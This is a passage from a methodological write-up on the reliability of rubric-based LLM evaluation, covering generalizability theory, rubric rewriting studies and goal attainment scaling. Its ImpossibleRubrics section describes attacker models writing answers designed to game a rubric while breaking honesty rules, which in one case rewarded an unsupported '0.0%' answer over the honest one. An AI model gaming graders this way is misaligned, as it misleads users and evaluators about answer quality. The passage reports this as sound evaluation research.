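- $\nu_{mpa}$ is a match between one rubric and one model's response that does not carry over to other prompts. A rubric for the question about bread dough might happen to give points for mentioning the temperature of the kitchen, which only one model did.

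A compliance score already averages over the criteria in a rubric, so these effects include the rubric author's choice of criteria and the item-sampling error from missing or unnecessary ones.

The model applies the theory's algebra in the standard way to a new facet, but the algebra does not determine how large the author components are in practice. Educational data help little because, as Brennan notes, most analyses of performance tests use a single rubric and so treat it as fixed. The theory also assumes that the prompts, authors and judges are random samples from the sets the evaluator would accept. Benchmarks rarely meet this assumption, because their prompts often come from whatever source was available. The theory does not require the scores to follow a bell curve.

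### Why one rubric per prompt is not enough to separate them

Most evaluations with individualized rubrics have one rubric for each prompt, so evaluators cannot separate a prompt's difficulty from its rubric's strictness by analyzing the scores. If a set of models averages 0.4 on a prompt, the prompt may be hard, or it may be easy but have a strict rubric. If a second author writes another rubric for the prompt and the same responses average 0.7 on it, at least part of the apparent difficulty came from the first rubric.

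The interactions have the same problem. If Model A does unusually well on that prompt, it may be good at the task, or the rubric may favor the way it usually responds. With one rubric per prompt, $\nu_{mp}$ always appears together with $\nu_{mpa}$, so their variances can't be estimated separately. Separating the prompt's effects from the rubric's therefore requires at least two rubrics for the same prompt, applied to the same responses. To learn whether an author is strict in general or only on one prompt, the evaluator also needs the same authors to write rubrics for several prompts.

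When a test includes only one condition of a facet, that facet's effects are confounded with others and cannot be estimated separately. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. Expanding a benchmark from 500 prompts to 5,000, still with one rubric each, gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of prompt and rubric but does not separate the two. A smaller additional study can separate them if it has at least two conditions of each facet. For an existing benchmark, that could mean commissioning second rubrics for a subset of prompts.

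### What cancels in a comparison, and what remains

Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts, and the same judges score them on the same rubrics. When the evaluator subtracts B's average from A's, every effect that is the same for all models drops out:

$$\bar{X}_A - \bar{X}_B = (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\text{A's average interactions} - \text{B's average interactions})$$

A harsh rubric that takes 0.2 off both models' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. So does a lenient judge in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter's example, who gives 4s and 5s where another judge gives 2s and 3s but ranks the models identically. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can therefore ignore how hard each rubric is, even though this may be the most visible difference between rubrics.

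The harshness cancels only when it affects all models equally. A very lenient or very strict rubric also narrows the gap between two models, and any change in that gap counts as an interaction in the score model. The cancellation also fails if the models answered different prompts, because they would then be scored with different rubrics.

The interactions with the model do not cancel. Their contribution to relative error follows from the rule for averages: the variance of an average of *n* independent effects is the variance of one effect divided by *n*. With $n_p$ prompts, $n_a$ authors and $n_j$ judges, all crossed, the relative error variance is

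$$
\begin{aligned}
\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = {}& \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ma}}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpa}}{n_p n_a} \\
&+ \frac{\sigma^2_{mpj}}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{maj}}{n_a n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpaj}}{n_p n_a n_j}
\end{aligned}
$$

Without the author terms, this is the formula that the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives for models, test items and raters.

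Adding prompts reduces only one of the two rubric terms. The accidental matches between rubrics and responses, $\nu_{mpa}$, are independent from prompt to prompt. One rubric happens to favor Model A and the next Model B, so these effects tend to balance out over many prompts, which is why $n_p$ appears in the denominator under $\sigma^2_{mpa}$. The author's tilt, $\nu_{ma}$, is the same on every prompt, so only adding authors reduces that term. If an author's fondness for numbered steps adds 0.03 to Model A's score on average, it adds 0.03 whether the evaluation has 10 prompts or 10,000.

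If a different author writes the rubric for each prompt, the authors' biases average out as prompts are added, because each new prompt brings a new author. The evaluator still cannot separate the prompt's effect from the rubric's, but both now contribute to an error that shrinks with the number of prompts, and the total error can be estimated correctly without knowing how much comes from each. This design therefore avoids much of the harm of having one rubric per prompt for someone who only wants to rank models. HealthBench comes closer to this design than a benchmark with one author does, since 262 physicians wrote its rubrics.

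This assumes that the authors' biases are independent. If all the acceptable authors like long answers, their preference for long-winded models becomes part of the universe score and isn't counted as error. The variance components for authors and judges measure disagreement, so they don't reveal a bias that all of them share.

### A worked example

These variance components are invented. They describe compliance scores between 0 and 1 in an evaluation with 100 prompts, one author for all the rubrics, and one judge. The universe-score variance between models is 0.0040, so a model's universe score is typically about 0.06 from the average.

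| Interaction | Component | Divided by | Contribution to relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model by prompt | 0.0120 | 100 | 0.00012 |
| Model by author | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.00050 |
| Model by judge | 0.0010 | 1 | 0.00100 |
| Model by prompt by author | 0.0040 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| The rest | 0.0060 | 100 | 0.00006 |
| Total | | | 0.00172 |

"The rest" stands for the four-way interaction and the judge's inconsistency from one reading to the next. To keep the sum short, the example sets the remaining two interactions, model by prompt by judge and model by author by judge, to zero. Each model gives only one response per prompt, so the model-by-prompt component includes random variation in a model's responses to the same prompt.

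The generalizability coefficient is

$$\frac{0.0040}{0.0040 + 0.00172} = 0.70$$

Model-by-prompt variance is the largest component, but it contributes little to the final error because the evaluation averages it over 100 prompts. Model-by-judge variance is only a twelfth as large, but it contributes more because the evaluation uses only one judge. The order of the two rubric components also reverses. The prompt-specific component is eight times the model-by-author component before averaging and less than a tenth of it afterward. The rubric author and the judge together account for 87% of the error, so adding prompts can reduce only the other 13%.

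The error in the difference between two models has twice this variance, because each model contributes its own error, so its standard deviation is about 0.06. If one model leads another by 0.05, repeating the evaluation with new prompts, another author and another judge could easily reverse their order.

The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the models were more alike, with a universe-score variance of 0.0010, the same evaluation would have the same error but a coefficient of only 0.37. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the models are close rather than that the scores are unusually noisy. Because the coefficient alone doesn't show which is true, Brennan recommends always reporting the variance components.

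### How the same data can suggest 0.96

The evaluator in this example could not find the figure of 0.70 from the evaluation itself. With one author and one judge, the data are just a table of models and prompts, like the invented one with three of each. The tilts of the author and the judge raise or lower a model's score on every prompt, exactly as real quality would. An analysis of the table would, on average, put the variance between models at

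$$0.0040 + 0.0005 + 0.0010 = 0.0055$$

and count only the components that vary between prompts as error, which come to 0.00022. The coefficient would be 0.0055/0.00572, or 0.96. It answers a narrower question, which is how well the results would hold up on new prompts with the same author and the same judge.

Brennan shows that this bias is structural, since a facet with one condition makes error variances too small and coefficients too large. To detect it, the evaluator has to compare the scores that different judges give to the same responses. Splitting the prompts into halves and checking that both rank the models alike would not reveal it, because the same tilts affect both halves. Averaging the coefficients from ten evaluations, each with a different single judge, would not reveal it either, because each coefficient has the same fault.

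Estimating these components takes at least two judges and two authors, but that minimum gives only a rough estimate. With two judges, the evaluator has to estimate the spread of judges' tilts from a single difference. When a random facet is confounded with a fixed one and no additional study is possible, Brennan suggests reporting a range. In his invented example of an essay test, each of two fixed types of essay has only one prompt. Treating both facets as random gives a coefficient of 0.63, and treating both as fixed gives 0.85. The correct value is 0.73.

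### Measuring models or measuring responses

A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing what the study measured. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses language models as raters. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, and two trained people and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. These coefficients measure how well the scores distinguish students, not how well the same raters could distinguish models by their responses.

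The difference matters because a judge's error can be small compared with the variation between responses but large compared with the variation between models. In the worked example, responses differ in quality because some models are better overall and because each model does better on some prompts than others. These two components add up to a variance of 0.0160, excluding differences in difficulty between prompts. The judge's tilt toward certain models has a variance of 0.0010, about 6% of that total, so it would barely show up in a study of whether the judge can tell good responses from bad ones. But it is 25% of the variance between models, which is 0.0040.

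In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of elementary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared each rating with an estimate of how much the teacher's students had learned, then divided the variation in the squared differences, rather than in the ratings themselves, among its sources. The choice of rating model accounted for about 7% of this variation and the choice of prompting strategy for about 2%, though the 95% interval for prompting strategy runs from 0% to 58%.

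A "prompt" in that study is an instruction to the rater, not a task for a model under test. The small share for models means changing the rating model would do little to bring ratings closer to students' learning. The models may still differ in quality, and a benchmark may still rank them without difficulty. An error that all 16 models made to the same extent would not appear in the shares, because it would raise the average squared difference without adding to its variation.

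### Adding users

When rubrics depend on the user, users become another facet. People usually bring their own questions, so prompts are nested in users. The NCME slides describe a map-reading test in which every student answered all the questions, but each question belonged to one of four passages, with six or seven questions per passage. An evaluation with real users has the same design, with models in place of students, users in place of passages and prompts in place of questions.

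Leaving out authors and judges for a moment, the relative error has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mu}}{n_u} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp:u}}{n_u\, n_{p:u}}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of users and $n_{p:u}$ is the number of prompts from each user. The model-by-user component, $\sigma^2_{mu}$, arises because different users are better served by different models, whatever they ask. The second component covers differences between prompts from the same user.

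Adding more prompts from the same users reduces only the error variance that comes from prompts within users. Suppose the model-by-user variance component is 0.0020 and the component for prompts within users is 0.0120. Ten users with ten prompts each would give an error variance of 0.00020 + 0.00012 = 0.00032. Fifty users with two prompts each would give 0.00004 + 0.00012 = 0.00016, which is half as much for the same total of 100 prompts.

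Nesting prompts within users makes their effects hard to separate, as nesting does elsewhere. If every model scores low on one user's prompts, the user may be demanding or may have asked hard questions. Pairing each prompt with several users would separate these explanations, as *PrefDisco* did with ten simulated users per problem. With real people, some would have to judge answers to questions they would never have asked.

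When users write their own rubrics, a user's rubrics may favor one model because it suits that user, or because the user writes criteria in a way that happens to reward it. The model-by-user component combines these two effects. To separate them, someone else who knows what the user wants would have to write a second set of rubrics for the same user and prompts.

The evaluator must also decide whether users are a random or a fixed facet. A company that wants the best model for its customers in general should treat the users in the test as a sample, so the model-by-user component counts as error. Someone choosing a model for one particular person should treat that user as fixed. The component then counts as part of the quality being measured, because a model that suits this user unusually well is the right choice for them.

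## How much scores change when a rubric is rewritten

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* measures how much the scores of the same patches change when a model writes new rubrics for the same tasks.

### Three rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks

Gerek and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. Each task comes with a reference patch, which is the change the project adopted, and tests that a correct patch should pass. Patches from 15 AI systems were already public for these tasks. For each of 100 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three rubrics independently, with the same instructions each time. GPT-5.4 was the judge.

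Gerek and colleagues also repeated the judging to see how much of any change in scores came from the judge alone. They chose four patches per task: the reference patch and the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring patches from the AI systems. The judge scored each of these 400 patches five times on every rubric.

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
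| Rank agreement among a task's four patches | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

The standard deviation of scores was about four times as large when the rubric was rewritten as when the judge scored again with the same rubric, which makes the variance roughly sixteen times as large. The judge's inconsistency explains almost none of the variation between rubrics. Each rubric's score was an average of five readings, which reduces the judge's contribution to the standard deviation from about 0.02 to 0.02/√5, or about 0.009.

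Rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of patches that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.96 means that about 98% of pairs kept their order, and 0.74 means that about 87% did. The last row of the table understates the contrast because the 63 tasks kept the same order across all five readings, while the 33 to 37 tasks only had to keep it between two rubrics.

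The AI systems had submitted 1,451 patches for these 100 tasks. The judge scored each patch once with each of its task's three rubrics, and a patch's score differed by 0.11 on average between one rubric and another. Although the individual criteria had changed, the three sets of rubrics averaged almost the same number of criteria (10.42, 10.47 and 10.44), and the share of weight on each broad category, such as the scope of the edit or the behavior of the code, differed by at most half a percentage point.

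### Why the average holds when single scores move

Despite these changes, the three sets of rubrics separated working patches from broken ones about equally well. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests scores higher than a randomly chosen one that fails them, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over the 77 tasks that had both kinds of patch, the average AUROC was 0.842 for two sets and 0.818 for the third. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

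Passing patches often still score higher than failing ones after a rubric is rewritten, partly because the two groups' scores are far apart. Across the whole benchmark, passing patches average 0.84 and failing ones 0.51, while a typical change is 0.11. Patches of similar quality are more likely to change order.

Changes on different tasks also partly cancel out. The AUROC for a single task changed from one rubric to the next, rising on some tasks and falling on others, with correlations between rubric sets of only 0.58 to 0.74. If a new rubric typically shifts a model's score by 0.08 on one task, and the shifts are independent, the model's average over 100 tasks shifts by about 0.008.

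Some of the instability within a task is also harmless, since a rubric's overall strictness cancels out when patches scored with the same rubric are compared. But a change in strictness alone would have left the patches in the same order, so the fall in rank agreement shows that the new rubrics also favored different patches.

The averages may also hold because the three rubrics share a bias, since the same model wrote them all from the same instructions. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the reference patch averaged 0.87 and those written differently averaged 0.78, with the widest gap on criteria about which parts of the code to edit. Some of the patches that resembled the reference may be better, but criteria that demand one particular solution would also produce this gap.

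### New rubrics, different failures

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, found similar instability with questions that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. The honest answer to such a question is to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no such number and report no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", which treats a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

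To test a rubric, an attacker model reads it and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge scores that answer and an honest one. The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a verifier model finds that the attacker's answer breaks the rules for honest answers to that question.

Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 hard questions. On 27 of the questions, the attack succeeded against some of the six rubrics and failed against others. Its overall success rate was 63%, compared with 71% with one rubric per question. Some of that fall is probably due to selection, because the 45 questions were chosen because earlier attacks on them had succeeded.

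Some of the 27 mixed results are not due to the rubrics. Each new rubric came with a new attack and new verdicts. In a separate check, Qin and colleagues repeated the test under identical conditions, and 3 of 22 results flipped. Six attempts also give more chances for a mixed result than two or three would.

In a smaller test with GPT-5.6 Sol, as in the coding study, the average was more stable than individual results. With three rubrics for each of 20 questions, the attack succeeded on 7, 7 and 6 questions. On 3 questions, it succeeded with some rubrics but not others. Using one rubric per question could therefore give a fairly good estimate of the failure rate but an unreliable list of which questions failed.

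### Human rubrics and generated ones

Scores can change more when the new rubric comes from a different kind of author. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses with existing human labels for the better one. For each prompt, two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Judge models then picked the better response with no rubric, with a generated rubric, or with the human one. Three of the seven judges had these accuracies:

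| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with generated ones. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators chose correctly 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Switching to the generated rubrics therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both people and Gemini, while replacing the human evaluators with Gemini lowered it by less than 10.

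One prompt in the data reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric required a response to notice this and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that assumed 3% and penalized one that asked.

These gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept difficult pairs, including ones where the worse response was much longer or better formatted, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The human rubrics also benefited from having two authors and a reviewer.

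*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* compares rubrics written by three models with physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench prompts. Standard measures, such as the similarity of the criteria or the correlation between scores, gave middling results and showed few differences between the models. The smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote criteria less similar to the physicians' than the other two did, and its rubrics were worse than Claude Opus 5's at separating good responses from bad ones. The other differences were not statistically significant.

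The study's own method is to change a response and see whether its scores on both rubrics change. A model edits the response as lightly as possible until it meets every criterion in one rubric, and a judge then scores it on the other. Responses edited to meet all of Opus 5's criteria also met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously failed. Editing responses to meet the other two models' rubrics produced no clear gain. Edits that made responses worse had a much larger effect, as responses edited to fail every generated criterion also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met.

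One explanation is that the rubrics share basic criteria, which a good response already meets, but differ in which improvements they reward. The results of editing responses to meet one criterion at a time fit this explanation. For 82% to 87% of the generated criteria that a response had failed, the response could be edited to meet the criterion without meeting any more of the physicians' criteria. Strong models meet most of the basic criteria, so a comparison between them may depend heavily on the criteria where rubrics agree least.

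The contrast between improvement and damage may be partly an artifact, because an edit that breaks every criterion in a rubric may also make the response worse in other ways. The contrast did not appear for responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

### Wording, choice of criteria and weights

A new rubric can reword requirements, include different ones, or change their weights. Each of these studies makes at least two of those changes at once, so none shows how much each change affects scores. Weights cannot explain the transfer study's results, because it counts criteria and ignores their points.

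Weights are the easiest to isolate. If the judge doesn't see them, as in Gerek and colleagues' design, the evaluator can recalculate the scores from the same verdicts with new weights. For positive weights, the effect follows from a short formula. Let $w$ be the weights of the criteria, $\bar{w}$ their mean, and $z$ the verdicts, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". Then

$$\text{weighted score} - \text{unweighted share met} = \frac{\text{cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

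The covariance, cov, is positive if the response tends to meet the heavier criteria and negative if it tends to miss them. Weights that are unrelated to the verdicts therefore make little difference. A response that meets seven of ten criteria scores 0.70 with equal weights, 7/16 (0.44) if the three criteria it misses have weight 3 and the rest have weight 1, and 21/24 (0.88) if those weights are swapped. These are the lowest and highest scores it can get with weights from 1 to 3, and its score under a real rubric will usually fall well between them.

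The choice of criteria can greatly affect scores. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* on 490 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false but convincing one. In the most detailed rubrics they used, 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. Removing those criteria lowered the AUROC on the hardest questions from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. The remaining criteria kept their wording, but the rubrics also became much shorter.

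The effect of wording is harder to isolate, and the evidence is indirect. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduces GER-Eval, in which models write rubrics and other models apply them. Agreement between judges was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when judges give the same ratings and near 0 when their ratings have little in common. On dialogues, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for criteria that Llama 3.3 wrote and from 0.40 to 0.78 for those GPT-4o wrote. On summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 for every criterion.

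Llama and GPT-4o each wrote a criterion called "relevance" for the dialogues, and agreement between judges was 0.73 with Llama's version and 0.54 with GPT-4o's. This suggests that the definition behind a familiar label affects how consistently judges apply it. But Siro and colleagues used one rubric for each dataset, and they tested whether judges using the same rubric agree, not whether two rubrics give the same scores. To test wording directly, researchers could paraphrase every criterion, have someone check that the meaning is unchanged, and compare the change in scores with the change from judging again with the original wording.

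### Errors that no criterion covers

Rewriting a rubric can reveal an omission only if the new version includes what the old one left out. Farrow and colleagues instead looked for omissions by putting known errors into responses and checking whether the scores fell. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and had a model insert one error into each copy of an answer without seeing the rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies.

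Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs, each containing an original answer and a version with an error. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Yet on all three benchmarks, the two answers most often received the same score. On HealthBench the AUROC was 0.599, so the original answer scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. On HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the result was close to chance.

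Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench when Farrow and colleagues tried two other judges, so the judge was not the main problem. The result depended on whether a criterion stated the fact that the error changed. The rubrics often covered treatment errors and failures to send a patient for urgent care, which a physician can anticipate. They rarely caught wrong doses or thresholds, even though the clinical reviewers agreed these errors mattered. To cover these errors, a physician would have to guess in advance which numbers a model might get wrong.

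When a rubric lists what a good answer should contain, adding a false claim to a complete answer does not lower its score unless some criterion penalizes the claim. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their benchmark of business-school cases.

Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, but only because the evaluators already knew which errors to look for. The new criteria caught 91% of invented evidence, though the judge also flagged real studies as inventions, especially recent ones. Checking each claim in a response against search results caught the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

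Rubrics that miss certain errors distort comparisons between models that make those errors at different rates. If the rubrics rarely mention doses, a model that often gets doses wrong will score too high relative to one that makes fewer dosing errors.

### Valid samples or mistaken rubrics

Two rubrics can give the same response different scores without either being wrong. Suppose a coding task has 30 equally important requirements, and two authors each write a rubric covering 10 of them. A patch that meets 21 of the 30 requirements might meet nine of one author's criteria and five of the other's. Both rubrics would be valid samples of the requirements, and the difference in scores would be sampling noise.

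The size of the differences is compatible with this. If authors chose their 10 criteria at random, the standard deviation of that patch's score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10} \times \frac{30 - 10}{30 - 1}} = 0.12$$

which is more than the 0.08 that Gerek and colleagues observed. So their result doesn't show that any criterion was mistaken. It doesn't show that the criteria were sound either, because one model writing three rubrics will tend to repeat the same criteria, mistaken ones included, and anything it leaves out every time adds nothing to the spread.

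Sampling more generated rubrics did not improve judging in RubricBench. As the number of rubrics rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. With human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. On 44 tasks from one project, Gerek and colleagues similarly found that rubrics with about 23 criteria separated passing from failing patches no better than rubrics with 12. If generated rubrics were valid samples, using more of them should cover more of the requirements and improve the judging. The lack of improvement suggests that they share errors or omissions, at least on RubricBench's difficult pairs, although judges may also handle long lists of criteria poorly.

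Comparing the criteria themselves is less conclusive. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria in RubricBench matched nothing in the human rubric, and Zhang and colleagues count these as hallucinations. But most of the human rubrics have only four to six criteria, so a generated criterion missing from one could still be a real requirement.

An experiment could separate sampling from error more directly. Several experts would first list the requirements independently, as Gerek and colleagues recommend for finding omissions. Patel and colleagues used part of this design to check their benchmark, having three annotators write their own rubrics before seeing the automated ones. Other experts would then review the lists together with the criteria from every rubric, without knowing who wrote each item, and decide which are real requirements. They would also settle the correct verdicts, so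 that the judge's mistakes do not count against a rubric.

If the rubrics differ only through sampling, the experts in this review will accept nearly all their criteria, and the average score over many rubrics will approach the score on the full list. If the rubrics contain errors, the experts will reject some criteria or find requirements that none of the rubrics include, and the average may approach the wrong value.

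The overlap between experts' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many requirements they all missed. If one expert lists 12 requirements and another lists 10, with 8 in common, they have found 14 between them. The formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures gives a total of 12 × 10/8 = 15, so about one requirement is still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both experts will think of the obvious requirements and may overlook the same subtle ones.

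An evaluator can reduce sampling noise by using more prompts, longer rubrics or more rubrics per prompt. But only someone who works independently of the usual rubric authors is likely to find the errors and omissions those authors share.

### Rewriting a rubric for an individual user

These studies concern rubrics for a task, a prompt or a dataset. None had several people write rubrics for the same user and prompt, so none measures how much a score depends on who interpreted the user's wishes. Scores could well depend more on the writer in that case, because a short description of a person leaves more to guess than a bug report and its codebase do.

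One guess about what a user wants can change a score a lot. When a first-time baker asked why bread dough rises, the response scored 2.8 out of 5 on a rubric that gave analogies 30% of the weight. If a second author decided that this baker did not care about analogies and moved that weight to brevity, the same response, with the same level on each criterion, would score 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.0.

An evaluator could use *PrefDisco*'s simulated users to test which part of a rubric changes the score most when it is rewritten. The evaluator would keep the user, the problem and the responses fixed, and regenerate the attributes, the preferred values and the weights separately. With real people, asking the user for a second rubric would mix the effect of rewriting it with changes in what the user wants. Having two people each write a rubric from the same record of what the user said would avoid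 this.

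## Comparing scores across prompts and users with different rubrics

If rewriting a rubric can change a response's score by a tenth or more, a score of 0.8 on one prompt may not mean better work than 0.7 on another. Each score is a share of the points available on a different list of criteria. The lists can differ in how many criteria they have, how hard the criteria are to meet, how much each one weighs, and whether they include deductions for faults.

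### One response, seven scores

Suppose someone asks why their bicycle chain keeps slipping. The response names a worn chain as the likely cause, explains how to measure the wear, and suggests adjusting the gear cable. It doesn't mention worn sprockets or say when to see a mechanic. A rubric with one criterion for each of these five points, equally weighted, gives it 0.60. Other authors might have made different choices:

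| Change to the rubric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Split "explains how to measure the wear" into three criteria, all met | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Add three easy criteria, such as "is about bicycles" | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Ask for the exact wear limit, which the response omits, instead of the method | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Triple the weight of naming the worn chain | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Triple the weight of the two missed criteria | 3/9 | 0.33 |
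| Deduct a point for not asking how old the chain is | (3 − 1)/5 | 0.40 |

The last row uses HealthBench's formula. Penalties also lower the worst possible score, which would fall from 0 on the original rubric to −1 with five points of possible deductions.

The number of criteria limits which scores are possible. With three equally weighted criteria, a response can score 0.67 or 1 but nothing in between.

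On any rubric without penalties, a score of 0.8 means the response earned 80% of the available points. But two responses with this score may differ in quality, in how hard they were to write, and in how much they would please their users.

### Comparisons within and across prompts

These differences do little harm when an evaluator compares models on the same prompts, because a strict rubric lowers every model's score. They matter for claims that compare scores from different rubrics, such as the claim that a model handles legal questions better than medical ones, that it serves older users worse than younger ones, or that any response scoring above 0.8 is good enough to use.

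One partial remedy is to compare each score with a reference model's score on the same rubric. By this measure, 0.6 on a rubric where the reference model gets 0.4 is better than 0.8 on one where it gets 0.9. This adjusts for difficulty but shows only relative performance, so a user whom all models serve equally badly will appear to be served as well as anyone else.

The same lead over a reference model may not mean the same thing for every user. Suppose a model scores 0.9 to the reference's 0.8 on one user's rubrics, and 0.6 to 0.5 on another's. If the first user's rubrics include many easy criteria that both models meet, the 0.1 lead there may reflect a larger difference in quality.

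### Goal attainment scaling

Mental health clinics faced a similar problem in the 1960s. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) describes a county clinic in Minneapolis that gave all its outpatients the same tests, whatever had brought them there. The clinicians objected that the tests did not reflect the aims of their therapy. One complaint about a standard personality questionnaire was, "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!"

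Kiresuk and Sherman instead proposed giving each patient personal goals and scoring them all on a common scale from −2 to +2. Before treatment, a clinician or committee chooses the goals and describes possible outcomes for each. Zero is the outcome they consider most likely, −2 is the worst they think likely, and +2 is the best they think likely. At least two points on each scale must be concrete enough for a stranger to judge. For a patient who depended heavily on his mother, one such point was returning to school. The clinic then assigns patients to treatments at random, and a follow-up worker later rates the outcome each patient reached.

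The ratings go into a single T-score. If goal *i* has weight $w_i$ and rating $x_i$, and $\rho$ is the assumed average correlation between a patient's ratings on different goals, then

$$T = 50 + \frac{10 \sum_i w_i x_i}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2 + \rho\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation that the weighted sum would have if each rating had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the clinicians predict outcomes well, T-scores therefore have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, however many goals each patient has.

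Kiresuk and Sherman suggest setting $\rho$ to 0.3. For a patient with two equally weighted goals, both rated +1, the score is

$$T = 50 + \frac{10 \times 2}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4}} = 50 + \frac{20}{1.61} = 62.4$$

A patient with one goal rated +1 would score 60, and a patient with five goals all rated +1 would score 65.1. The second score is higher because patients exceed the prediction on all five goals less often than on one. Compliance scores don't make this adjustment, so meeting 80% of five criteria scores the same as meeting 80% of fifty.

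Rubric scores and T-scores differ mainly in their zero point. A compliance score measures how close a response comes to meeting every criterion, while a T-score measures how a patient did relative to a prediction for that patient. Ambitious and modest goals can therefore count equally, as long as the clinicians correctly judged how hard each would be.

Patients will appear to do unusually well if their goals are too easy. Kiresuk and Sherman point out that this does not bias a comparison between treatments, because random assignment spreads easy goals evenly among them. But they advise caution when comparing T-scores over time, or between programs that set goals differently. The same caution applies to rubric scores, which compare models instead of treatments. But because every model can answer every prompt, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on random assignment to balance the difficulty.

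Weighting goals by difficulty does not make scores comparable across patients. *Balance and Coordination Improvements in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) describes weights calculated as importance times difficulty, so a hard goal can count for more than an easy one for the same patient. But if all of a patient's goals are equally easy, the difficulty factor cancels out of the formula. That patient gets the same T-score as someone with equally high ratings on goals that are all hard.

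### Agreement on ratings and on goals

*A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) found 12 studies that reported agreement between raters. Eight used an intraclass correlation, which was 0.9 or higher in five. The lowest was 0.48, between therapists and an assessor who did not know which treatment patients had received.

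Most of these figures show how consistently people rate progress toward goals already set, which corresponds to judges applying the same rubric. Agreement on the goals themselves can be much lower. In one panic disorder trial in the review, independent goal setters and therapists agreed on the content of patients' goals only 43% of the time, though the trial did not report how it calculated this. Raters also don't always agree on how difficult a goal is. In a study of goals for children with autism, the intraclass correlation for difficulty was 0.96 in one sample but 0.59 in another, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.81.

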